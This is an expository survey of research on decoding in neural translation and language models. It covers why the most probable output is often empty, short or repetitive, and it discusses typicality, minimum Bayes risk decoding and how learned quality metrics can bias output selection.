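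### Searching among acceptable outputs only

If a few distractors hide a large number of good outputs, a program could exclude the distractors and look for the most probable output that remains. Yoshida and colleagues call this attribute-conditional search. For an input x, it looks for the output y that maximizes

P(y | x, A(y) = a)

where A is some property of the output and a is the value it should have. Fixing the length, as in their exact searches, is a simple case. Other properties, such as "does not repeat the question", are harder to check before the output is complete.

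Their approximate method adds a classifier to beam search. The classifier reads a partial output and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the desired property. By Bayes' rule, requiring the property multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's estimate after that token, divided by its estimate before it. Over a whole partial output, these fractions cancel except for the last estimate and a constant. The score is therefore simply

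log-likelihood + log(latest classifier estimate)

They tried this on LLaMA-7B, the language model whose most probable reply to an instruction was usually empty. They generated replies to 14,000 instructions and scored them with a reward model, a network trained to predict how much people will like an answer. About 18% of the replies counted as good, meaning they were not empty and scored above a cutoff. The classifier learned to predict from the beginning of a reply whether the full reply would be good.

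The test used 248 new instructions and a beam width of 5. Three human raters preferred the guided search for 55.0% of the instructions and ordinary beam search for 30.5%, with ties for 14.6%. Ratings from the language model GPT-4 were similar, at 56.9% and 26.2%. When ordinary beam search did not return an empty reply, the guided reply received a higher reward 59.9% of the time and a lower one 19% of the time, so the improvement did not come only from avoiding empty replies.

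These results show that the method improves LLaMA-7B's answers, but they are weaker evidence that good answers rank just below the distractors in probability. The reward model scores general quality, so the classifier added outside information about which answers people like. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment suggestive. A stricter test would use a classifier that detects only empty, repeated or garbled replies.

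### Exposure bias

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, link the curse to how models are trained. In training, the model always continues from the reference translation, never from its own earlier tokens, which may be wrong. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. A model that has seen only correct beginnings may rely too much on the words already written and too little on the source, so that one early mistake leads to others.

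Wang and Sennrich trained German–English systems on medical texts and tested them on computer manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. About a third of these translations were hallucinations, meaning fluent or partly fluent text unrelated to the source, compared with 1% to 2% on medical texts. One system translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning from a medicine leaflet.

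To find out why, they compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the tokens of both sentences had about the same probability. A translation that starts wrong therefore gets almost no further penalty, and a wide beam is more likely to keep such a start.

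He and colleagues describe the same gap in the training objective. Training makes the right token the most probable one after a correct beginning, but it doesn't require a token to become less probable when the beginning is wrong.

Wang and Sennrich then trained their systems further with minimum risk training. This method samples four translations of each sentence from the model, compares them with the reference, and makes the better ones more probable, so the model learns from its own outputs as well as from references. The table gives average BLEU on the unfamiliar texts, with the share of hallucinations in brackets.

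| Training | Width 1 | Width 4 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no label smoothing | 8.9 (28%) | 9.7 (35%) | 9.3 (37%) |
| Then minimum risk training | 9.1 (24%) | 10.2 (29%) | 9.9 (33%) |
| Standard, label smoothing | 10.6 (27%) | 11.2 (33%) | 9.4 (39%) |
| Then minimum risk training | 11.3 (24%) | 12.0 (26%) | 10.9 (32%) |

Hallucinations increased with beam width in all four systems. With label smoothing, minimum risk training reduced the BLEU loss between widths 4 and 50 from 1.8 points to 1.1. Without smoothing, it reduced the loss from 0.4 to 0.3. Leaving out label smoothing reduced the loss more than minimum risk training did, although it also lowered the scores at narrow widths. The hallucination rates at width 50 come from 200 translations per system, so a difference such as 39% against 32% could be due to chance.

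### Which evidence separates the causes

Minimum risk training changes two things at once, so its results do not isolate the effect of exposure bias. It lets the model learn from its own outputs, and it compares whole translations, which ordinary training never does. Either change could make a bad output less probable. Ott and colleagues mention getting similar results with models trained on whole translations, which suggests that such training does not solve the problem of copies.

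A more informative test is whether the bad output occurs in the training data about as often as the model predicts. For copies, the two rates roughly match. The model's probability of starting a copy matched the actual rate in the English–French data. In the experiment with added copies, random samples contained the right number of copies overall if partial copies were included. In this case the model has learned a fault in the data, and the solution is to clean the data or block the copies.

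Training data doesn't explain hallucinations, since no medical training set pairs a religious verse with a warning about driving. It often doesn't explain empty outputs either. Shi and colleagues' models produced them even though their training data contained none. Yoshida and colleagues attribute their story model's empty endings to model error, because its training stories were much cleaner than translation data. In these cases the model's probabilities are wrong. The low-entropy argument still explains why such a small error can matter, because even a tiny probability can exceed that of any single good answer.

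He and colleagues made model error very small by testing models on 2,000 of the sentences they were trained on. The models had learned their training data very closely, with no label smoothing or other regularization. For English–German, exact search with very short outputs ruled out scored 52.5 BLEU, against 53.8 for a beam of width 5. On new sentences, an ordinary model had scored 27.3 with exact search and 30.5 with the beam. Reducing model error thus cut exact search's disadvantage from about 10% to 2.5% but did not eliminate it. The remaining gap could come from exposure bias, since a model that is accurate after correct beginnings may not be accurate after wrong ones. It could also come from bad pairs in the training data, which included text from the web.

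Large language models have related problems. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that even a model with very small errors at each step can get worse over a long text, because it builds on its own flawed output. In randomly sampled text, this can show up as growing uncertainty and incoherence. Greedy search and beam search tend to produce the opposite, flat and repetitive text that often gets stuck in loops, as described in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). A loop resembles a copy in that each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. But a narrow beam protects less against loops than against copies, because greedy search gets stuck in loops too.

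## Whether the most probable output should be a good one

Stahlberg and Byrne took their empty translations as evidence of a serious error in the model, assuming that a good model would give its highest probability to a good translation. Eikema and Aziz question that assumption. They argue that researchers have judged translation models almost entirely by their most probable outputs, which may reveal little about what else a model has learned. In their view, much of the fault lies with the decision rule of returning the most probable output.

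The answer affects what engineers should change. If the model is wrong, it needs better training or data, but if the rule of choosing the most probable output is wrong, engineers can keep the model and select its outputs another way.

### Why the most probable outcome can be unusual

Yoshida gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of each toss. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but its probability is only 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so nobody would ever see it. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and the number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

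For a coin that favors heads, a perfect model would assign the highest probability to 100 heads out of all sequences of 100 flips. Someone who saw only that sequence would conclude that the coin never lands tails.

Information theory describes this with the idea of typicality. The information content of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. Entropy, written H, is the average information content over all outcomes. An outcome x is typical if its information content is close to the entropy:

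|−log P(x) − H| < ε

where ε is a small number. For the 100 tosses, the entropy is 97.1 bits. A sequence with 60 heads also carries 97.1 bits, so it is typical. The sequence of 100 heads carries only 73.7 bits, which makes it too probable to be typical.

Eikema and Aziz apply the same reasoning to translation. A model divides its probability among an enormous number of possible outputs, so even the most probable one, the mode, may hold only a tiny share. The mode can therefore be short even when the model assigns most of its probability to longer translations.

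An untypical output can still be good. In another of Yoshida's examples, every sentence has four words. Each position has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with a probability of 1% each. The most probable sentence consists of the four common words, but it occurs on average only once in 10,000 sentences, and about 66% of sentences contain no common word. A translator of technical manuals might want this plain sentence, but using it in a novel would lose the author's style.

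### What samples show about translation models

Eikema and Aziz drew random samples from their models to study them as whole distributions. They trained one pair of Transformers to translate between German and English, with 5.9 million sentence pairs, and others to translate between English and Nepali or Sinhala, with far less data. Besides the differences in length described earlier, they compared how often words and pairs of words occurred. In most cases, human translations matched the training data best, followed by samples and then beam search outputs.

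Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence, and these also showed how thinly the models spread their probability. The table gives the range of results across translation directions. The held-out sentences came from the same collections as the training data.

| Result for 1,000 samples | Held-out sentences, all languages | Test sentences, German | Test sentences, Nepali and Sinhala |
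|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability covered | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences with 1,000 different samples | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences whose beam search output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

For more than half of the German test sentences, 1,000 randomly sampled translations did not include the one that beam search returned. Empty outputs were also rare. Depending on the translation direction, they appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, and those sentences averaged only 1.2 empty outputs per 1,000 samples.

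Ott and colleagues found that probability was similarly spread out in an English–French system that translated well. Professional translators preferred its output to the human reference 46.4% of the time and the reference 42.0% of the time. Even so, 10,000 sampled translations covered only 24.9% of the system's total probability.

Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary". Ott and colleagues' figures suggest that this is overstated for some sentences. In their system, the five outputs of a width-5 beam covered on average 14.6% of the probability, more than half the average for 10,000 samples. However, a few sentences with one obvious translation could account for much of the 14.6%.

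A sample can have realistic word counts and still be a poor translation. On the German-English test sentences, single samples had much lower METEOR scores than beam search outputs. They scored 20.5 against 34.9 when translating into German, and 26.6 against 39.4 when translating into English. Eikema and Aziz reply that they use samples to examine the model and do not propose returning one at random. Some of the samples were good translations, and using the reference to pick the best of 30 would have given scores of 35.7 and 41.0, slightly above beam search.

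Ott and colleagues see the low quality of samples as a fault in the model. They find that it spreads too much probability over the possible outputs and so underestimates the probability of individual good translations. If they are right, the flat distribution that makes the mode unreliable is partly due to a flaw in the model. Eikema and Aziz's claim is compatible with this, since they hold the decision rule only "at least partially responsible".

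Yoshida agrees that a bad mode is poor evidence about a model as a whole, but doubts that modes are bad because their probability is low. When exact search was restricted to translations of a given length, the result was often good, although it was less probable than the empty output it replaced. Yoshida suggests judging a decision rule by how it would perform with a perfect model of the training data. Picking the mode can fail this test, because bad outputs that are rare in the data may still each be more probable than any single good one.

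### Tasks with fewer right answers

If the trouble comes from having many good outputs, the most probable output should be reliable in tasks that have only one good output. Word inflection is close to being such a task. Given the German noun "Bruder" (brother) and the label "genitive plural", a system has to write "Brüder". In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) ran exact search on models that write inflected words one character at a time, in 90 languages.

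With a Transformer, the most probable output was never the empty string. Greedy search reached 90.34% accuracy, while exact search and beam search with widths of 10 and 100 all reached 90.37%. A beam of width 100 always found the most probable output, but with a German–English translation model the same width missed it for 44.3% of sentences.

The Transformer gave empty outputs an average log-probability of −6.56, or about 1 in 700, which is much higher than the roughly 1 in 10,000 seen in translation models. They were still less probable than the inflection the model produced, because that one answer held most of the probability, with an average log-probability of −0.617, or about 54%.

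Forster and colleagues also tested a neural version of the hidden Markov model, an older design. Its most probable output was empty for 2.03% of words overall, but for 8.65% in languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples and 81.25% in Zarma, which had 56. They therefore suggest that the failures in translation come from either too many acceptable outputs or too little training data for such a hard task, but their results don't show which. Inflected words are also short, so the right answer loses probability over only a few tokens.

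Stahlberg and colleagues compared translation with grammar correction, where outputs are whole sentences. To measure how uncertain a task is, they used test sets with several human answers for each input and calculated

u = average edit distance between two human answers / average length of the answers

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. If two ten-word answers differ by three substituted words, u is 0.3. At every sentence length, u was higher for translation than for grammar correction.

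The translation and grammar correction models were Transformers of the same design and size. In translation, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. In grammar correction, scores leveled off at about width 10 and did not fall. The grammar model's best correction had an average probability of 40%. On one test set, its ten best candidates together held more than half of the probability for about three quarters of the sentences. The translation model's candidates reached half for only a tiny fraction of sentences, even with beams of up to 1,000.

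The pattern also appeared within translation. The more the human translations of a sentence differed, the less total probability the 100 most probable candidates had, with a rank correlation of −0.53. Differences between the human translations were more weakly correlated with greedy search errors, at 0.24.

These results fit Eikema and Aziz's argument, since the same kind of network has a good mode in one task and a bad one in another. But grammar correction is also easier for reasons that have little to do with the number of right answers. The correct output is mostly a copy of the input, so the input almost determines its length. Copying the whole input is useless as a translation, but in grammar correction it only leaves some mistakes uncorrected.

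### Open-ended text

Writing a story or continuing an article allows many more good outputs than translation does. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) conclude that maximizing probability is the wrong objective for such tasks. Beam search with the language model GPT-2 produced repetitive text. Text written by people had a much lower probability per token, and the probability varied much more from one token to the next. Holtzman and colleagues argue that people do not try to write the most probable sentence.

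"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposed nucleus sampling as an alternative to searching for the most probable text. At each step, the program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities. This excludes the many very improbable tokens, whose probabilities are unreliable, without always taking the most probable one.

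In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) measured how human ratings of text change with its likelihood. They gave a GPT-2 model the first 20 words of news articles and had it write continuations of exactly 30 tokens. Crowdworkers rated these on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap.

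A 2020 version of the paper puts the turning point at a log-probability of −58.09, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.14 per token. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt. The exact turning point is uncertain because the curve is based on 100 texts from one model, and each plotted point averages only five of them.

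Length bias cannot explain this decline because every continuation had the same length. In translation, however, fixing the length alone made exact search as good as beam search, at least for the sentences on which Stahlberg and Byrne could complete the search. Likelihood seems to be a less reliable guide when the input does little to determine what the output should contain.

Texts beyond the turning point held less than 0.5% of the probability, so random sampling would seldom produce one. Yet of all the methods tested, raters liked the output of plain random sampling least. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor quality to training, which pushes the model to give good text a high probability but doesn't ensure that all high-probability text is good. Training penalizes a model heavily for giving a human sentence almost no probability, but only lightly for giving some to a sentence that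 nobody would write. When the researchers put quality ahead of variety, nucleus sampling did best.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use likelihood only where it seemed to work. Their program discarded every text beyond the turning point and favored the more probable of the rest, but it still did worse than methods that adjust the choice of each token. So even in the range where ratings tended to rise with likelihood, likelihood was not a good way to choose texts.

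*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) reports that the relationship between likelihood and quality varies by task. According to Yoshida's summary, more probable outputs were better in translation and summarization but worse in story writing. Yoshida also describes a 2023 study by Josifoski and colleagues that found a mostly negative relationship in translation. The two translation results may be compatible. If quality first rises and then falls as likelihood increases, the direction of the relationship depends on which outputs a study compares.

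Typicality may explain the turning point. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 study led by Clara Meister that located the turning point near the entropy of human text. The study's hypothesis is that readers prefer text that carries about as much information as human writing usually does. More probable text carries less information, as the sequence of 100 heads does. This idea led to locally typical sampling, which favors tokens whose information content is close to the average the model expects at that step.

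Yoshida points out that information content alone cannot distinguish a surprising but useful word from a spelling mistake, because the two may have the same probability.

### Evenly spread information

If the most probable output is such a poor target, it is odd that beam search works well, since that is the output it searches for. Likelihood alone doesn't explain its success. Ott and colleagues found that beam search outputs had higher BLEU scores than random samples of similar likelihood. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) proposes that a narrow beam also favors text whose information is evenly spread.

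The idea comes from research on human language. The uniform information density hypothesis holds that when speakers can express something in several grammatical ways, they prefer the one that spreads the information most evenly. For example, many people would prefer "How big is the family that you cook for?" to the same question without "that". Without it, the word "you" has to both signal the start of a new clause and convey part of its content.

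The information content of a single token is called its surprisal, written uₜ for the token at step t. Meister and colleagues looked for a score that would make beam search an exact method, meaning that the output it returns is always the one with the best score. They used

log P(y | x) − λ R(y)

where R is a penalty and λ sets its strength. For greedy search, the penalty is

R(y) = Σₜ (uₜ − surprisal of the most probable token at step t)²

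The difference in brackets is the same as Cohen and Beck's discrepancy gap. When λ is 0, the best output is the mode. Increasing λ raises the penalty for every departure from the most probable next token, until the best output is the one that greedy search finds. Meister and colleagues prove a similar result for wider beams, with a penalty that applies to the whole set of partial outputs in the beam.

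They then tried four penalties that measure uneven or high surprisal more directly:

- the variance of the surprisals
- the average squared difference between neighboring surprisals
- the largest surprisal in the output
- the sum of the squared surprisals

The last of these penalties can rank a translation above the empty output. In the earlier example, the empty output had a log-probability of −10.1, all from one token. A 30-token translation with a probability of 0.7 per token had −10.7, so it ranked lower. The squared surprisals add up to 102 for the empty output and only 3.8 for the translation. Subtracting λ = 0.1 times these sums gives scores of −20.3 and −11.1, so the translation now ranks higher. A 60-token translation with the same probability per token would score −22.2 and would need a larger λ to outrank the empty output.

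In the translation experiments, raising λ in the greedy penalty brought the BLEU score of exact search close to that of beam search at its best width. BLEU was also higher when surprisals varied less within each sentence. In a test on 1,000 sentences, ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500, but with the best penalty it still scored 36.4 at width 500.

This is good evidence that the penalties work, but weaker evidence that they work by promoting evenness. The variance and the difference between neighbors measure evenness most directly, and they helped least. The more successful penalties also discourage improbable tokens regardless of evenness, much like Cohen and Beck's limits on the discrepancy gap. Length normalization, which ignores evenness, also recovered most of the loss, keeping the score at width 500 above 35.

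Holtzman and colleagues' results also fit the theory poorly. They found that the probability of tokens varied more in human text than in beam search output. If evenness made text good, the repetitive machine text should have been better. Meister and colleagues could answer that the hypothesis applies only when comparing sentences with the same content, and repetitive text conveys less. This restriction makes evenness a more plausible explanation for translation, where the source largely fixes the content, than for open-ended writing.

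### Models trained on human feedback

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned only to predict text. Developers now usually train language models further on human feedback. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers with high rewards while staying close to its original behavior.

Tan and colleagues studied how likelihood and reward are related after such training. In the ideal case, the new model's probability for a text y is

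q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here p is the original model's probability, r is the reward, β controls how closely the new model stays to the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y) / β − log Z

By typicality, any large collection of samples from the new model will have almost the same average log q. A collection with a higher average log p than another must therefore have a lower average reward.

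They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more or less likely. Individual texts with higher likelihood tended to have higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38, but across collections of texts, the correlation between average likelihood and average reward was −0.93. This kind of reversal between individuals and groups is called Simpson's paradox. Higher temperatures produced collections with lower likelihood and higher reward.

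The result does not settle whether the most probable output of a model trained on feedback is a good one. Tan and colleagues measured likelihood under the original model, whereas a search would use the feedback-trained model's probabilities. They also measured quality with a reward model, not human ratings.

There is some reason to expect such training to improve a model's most probable output. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares the language model Llama-3-8B before and after it. The original model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse, but a reward model gave the trained model's answers 5.95 times the quality score. The paper attributes both differences to the training, which concentrates probability on fewer, better tokens. That would make answering a question more like correcting grammar, where fewer outputs compete for probability.

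Yoshida saw the same narrowing in July 2023, when 18 of 20 sonnets that GPT-4 wrote about language processing began with the word "Upon". Yoshida suggests that searching for probable outputs might work well on such models but could fail again if developers made the models' answers more varied. A stock reply such as "I can't." could then be more probable than any single good sonnet, even if raters had mistakenly given it top marks only very rarely.

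Direct evidence from newer models is scarce. Zenn and Geiping's 2026 tests come closest, but they measured accuracy on benchmarks. Nobody seems to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a feedback-trained model, comparing the likelihood it assigns to its own answers with human ratings of them.

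## Choosing translations by similarity and quality scores instead of likelihood

Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding instead of searching for the most probable output. This method returns the candidate that is, on average, most similar to other samples from the model. Researchers had used it before neural translation, in speech recognition by 2000 and in statistical translation by 2004.

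### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

In the version that Eikema and Aziz tested, the program works as follows:

1. Draw a number of random translations of the source sentence from the model.
2. Score each one against all the samples with a similarity measure, as if the samples were human references.
3. Average the scores of each candidate.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

With C for the set of candidates, y₁ to y_S for the samples and u for the similarity measure, the output is

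argmax over h in C of (1/S) Σₛ u(h, yₛ)

The "risk" in the name is the expected dissimilarity between the returned translation and a correct one. Correct translations aren't available at run time, so the method uses the samples in their place.

Suppose a program samples three candidate translations of the German sentence "Das Kind schläft in der Küche", and one is a copy of the source. It measures the similarity of two candidates as the share of the six word positions where their words match, and it doesn't compare a candidate with itself.

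| Candidate | Model probability | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The child sleeps in the kitchen" | 0.003 | 0.67 and 0.17 | 0.42 |
| "The kid sleeps inside the kitchen" | 0.001 | 0.67 and 0 | 0.33 |
| "Das Kind schläft in der Küche" | 0.008 | 0.17 and 0 | 0.08 |

A search for the most probable output would return the copy, but here the copy ranks last because its only overlap with the other candidates is the word "in", which appears in one of them. An empty output would also rank last because it shares no words with any candidate. The method doesn't protect against a mistake that many samples share, because those samples would raise one another's scores.

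Eikema and Aziz point out that choosing the most probable output is a special case of this rule. If u is 1 when two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise, a candidate's expected score is its probability. This measure gives a near-perfect paraphrase a 0, the same score it gives a copy of the source.

Their first results were mixed. They drew 30 samples per sentence and used METEOR, a word-overlap score, both to choose the translations and to judge them.

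| Test sentences | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| German–English | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| English–Nepali | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Nepali–English | 17.2 | 16.6 |
| English–Sinhala | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Sinhala–English | 18.4 | 17.7 |

The paper describes the method as consistently better than beam search for the languages with little training data, but on these test sentences it was consistently better only when translating out of English. Averaged over the four Nepali and Sinhala directions, it scored 26.0 and beam search scored 24.3. Beam search scored 25.9 when the models were trained with label smoothing, almost as high as the new method. Using METEOR both to choose translations and to score them also favored the new method.

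### Learned quality metrics

A similarity measure based on shared words favors common wordings, because they are the most likely to match other samples. Researchers therefore turned to learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new translation. BLEURT compares a candidate with a reference, and COMET also uses the source sentence. Quality estimation metrics, such as CometKiwi, use only the source and the candidate. They score each candidate by itself, so 1,000 candidates need 1,000 scores instead of a million comparisons.

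Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, used BLEURT to choose among 1,000 samples per sentence from a large Transformer. Professional translators marked errors in the results. Each major error counted 5 points and most minor errors 1, so lower scores are better. The table gives average scores for English–German.

| Output | BLEU | BLEURT | Log-probability | Human error score |
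|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.03 |
| Chosen by similarity in BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.86 |
| Chosen by similarity in BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.39 |

The translations chosen with BLEURT had significantly fewer or milder errors than those from beam search, although the model assigned them probabilities about 400,000 times lower on average. Major errors of inappropriate terminology fell from 151 to 98. For German–English, the error score also fell, from 0.35 to 0.27, but the difference was not significant.

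A good translation can be improbable. For example, one German sentence says that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning people could see it coming. Beam search translated this literally as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", which had a log-probability of −2.8. A human translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", which had a log-probability of −18.1.

Low probability does not make a translation good. In the same study, Freitag and colleagues also used two quality estimation metrics to choose from the 1,000 samples. The chosen translations were even less probable, at around −32, and some had nothing to do with the source. On a scale from 0 to 6, professional translators gave the two metrics' selections 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for the BLEURT selection. A metric that scores each candidate alone can be badly wrong about a strange sample,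 and no comparison with the other samples corrects the error.

Selection by BLEURT also failed when the samples came from a smaller Transformer. BLEURT scored the chosen translations 0.8 points above beam search, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. The samples serve both as candidates and as substitutes for a human reference, and poor samples hurt in both roles. When the researchers combined samples from both models, the BLEURT score fell more when the smaller model supplied the candidates than when it supplied the references.

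### Errors that the metric overlooks

Translations chosen with a similarity measure reflect that measure's biases. For example, earlier work had found that translations chosen with BLEU tend to be too short. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this effect to look for faults in COMET. They used COMET to choose among 100 samples per sentence for translation between German and English, then read the results.

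They noticed wrong numbers and names in the chosen translations. One had a musician leaving a band in 1980, where the source had 1970. Another misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". In such cases, most of the samples had the correct number or name.

They then checked every number in the test set. After excluding false alarms, such as "3 pm" translated as "15:00", they found errors in 4.4% of numbers in translations chosen with BLEU, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

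To measure the weakness directly, they made small changes to human translations and recorded how much the 2020 version's average score fell. Replacing a whole number with another lowered it by about 0.05, and replacing a random noun lowered it by about 0.33. The difference remained when they edited beam search outputs and compared them with human references, so low-quality samples were not the cause.

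Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that such errors may have been too rare in COMET's training data, which came from translation systems entered in annual competitions. Their own beam search outputs also contained fewer wrong numbers than any of the selections from samples. The weakness may do little harm when COMET only scores beam search outputs, but it matters when COMET is used to choose from random samples, which contain many more such errors.

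Adding the missing kind of example to COMET's training data helped only partly. The researchers retrained it with about 61,000 extra translations in which they had altered a number or name and lowered the rating. For German–English, a score for how well the numbers matched the source rose from 90.3 to 92.7, still below beam search's 95.9. The retrained metric agreed with human rankings of translation systems about as well as the original did, so this standard test would not have shown the difference.

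### Gains that human raters did not confirm

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the comparison with a large language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and a wide range of metrics. For each source text, they sampled 128 translations and used each metric to select one. Human raters then marked errors in the translations of 400 texts in each of six language pairs.

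The translations selected with each metric scored high on that metric and on most related ones. For instance, selecting with MetricX-QE, a quality estimation metric from Google, also raised the average score on XCOMET, a learned metric from a different family, from 82.3 to 84.4. But the raters generally found selection with a single metric no better than greedy search, and significantly worse in four combinations of metric and language pair.

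In a Chinese example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET both selected a translation in which the seller says they "don't have it in stock yet". The translation reads smoothly, and XCOMET gave it a perfect score, but the rater penalized it 10 points for inaccuracy.

These results conflict with those of Freitag and colleagues, although Markus Freitag worked on both studies. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came largely from fluency and style, which language models now handle well without help. Their raters preferred greedy search's translations to the human references in all six language pairs. When fluency can improve little, a loss of accuracy matters more. The studies also used different metrics, since the 2024 raters did not assess translations selected with BLEURT. Only one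 person rated each translation in the 2024 study.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the general problem metric interference, which occurs when the same metric or a related one is used both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. They tested choosing from only 20 candidates generated by Tower-v2, a language model built for translation. Choosing translations with COMET raised the English–Chinese COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2.

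When a larger model replaced a smaller one, COMET and chrF (a score based on shared characters) moved in the same direction for more than 70% of individual translations. When COMET selection replaced greedy search, COMET rose while chrF fell for about a third of translations. Selection with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly, but less strongly.

In a public competition in 2024, a version of Tower that used COMET to select its outputs came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human judges. The organizers' automatic ranking used MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, not COMET.

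The problem persists in recent work. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026), choosing among 256 candidate English–German translations with COMET raised the COMET score from 75.1 to 83.1 but lowered BLEU from 23.2 to 22.7. Choosing with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 7.4 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4. Both methods also raised scores on the other learned metrics, which could mean that the translations improved or that these metrics share a bias.

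### Combining metrics and judging independently

Of the remedies, selecting with several metrics at once has the strongest evidence from human evaluation. Kovacs and colleagues had each metric rank the 128 candidates, then chose the candidate with the best average rank. The best combination included both learned metrics and word-overlap scores. Raters found its translations significantly better than those of greedy search overall, and this combination was the best system in five of the six language pairs.

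Combining metrics works if they make different mistakes. In the example about the seller, CometKiwi and COMET scored the inaccurate translation lower than the one from greedy search, so the combination selected another. But running many networks takes a lot of computation. A faster version first uses quality estimation to keep the best 32 candidates and compares only those, which reduces comparisons per metric from about 16,000 to about 1,000.

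Soetedjo and colleagues tried to correct a single metric. They arranged the pairwise scores in a table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each reference, and used singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns of decreasing strength. Keeping only the strongest few should preserve what the samples have in common and discard the metric's quirks. Choosing translations with BLEURT and keeping only one pattern raised BLEU from 21.8 to 22.3 but lowered BLEURT from 61.1 to 60.1. The method did not help when translations were chosen with BLEU. These gains are small, and all are in automatic scores.

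Evaluating translations with a metric that wasn't used to select them is a sensible precaution, but it can still mislead in either direction. Metrics related to the one used for selection tend to overrate the chosen translations, while word-overlap metrics, which have different biases, can underrate them. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, BLEU fell by almost nine points even though professional translators found the translations better. According to He and colleagues, a 2022 comparison found that selection with COMET beat beam search when the results were scored with COMET, but that beam search was still ahead for large models when the results were scored with BLEU.

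Pombal and colleagues therefore tried to correct COMET's scores for translations that COMET had helped select. They trained a statistical model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations that COMET had not influenced. Across all systems in the 2024 competition, the corrected and original scores agreed equally well with the human ranking, both at 0.828 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among the strongest systems, the corrected score did slightly better, at 0.685 against 0.678. A version that used only metrics with access to a reference translation reached 0.866 on all systems, but the researchers chose that version using the same test data. For now, human ratings remain the safest check on a system that selects its outputs with a learned metric.

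### Larger pools of candidates

Selecting by likelihood has more chances to pick a bad output when the beam is wider, and so does selecting by a quality metric when there are more samples. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed data in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They drew up to 1,024 translations per sentence from Qwen2.5 language models and selected one with CometKiwi. The table compares their results for a 7-billion-parameter model with two results for selection by likelihood, from He and colleagues and from Murray and Chiang. The COMET scores come from a version that does not use a 100-point scale.

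| Selected by | Number of candidates | Judged by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, English–German | 5 → 100 | COMET | 0.498 → 0.426 |
| Likelihood, Russian–English | 10 → 1,000 | BLEU | 24.9 → 3.7 |
| CometKiwi, English–Chinese | 1 → 8 → 1,024 | BLEU | 35.2 → 35.8 → 35.4 |
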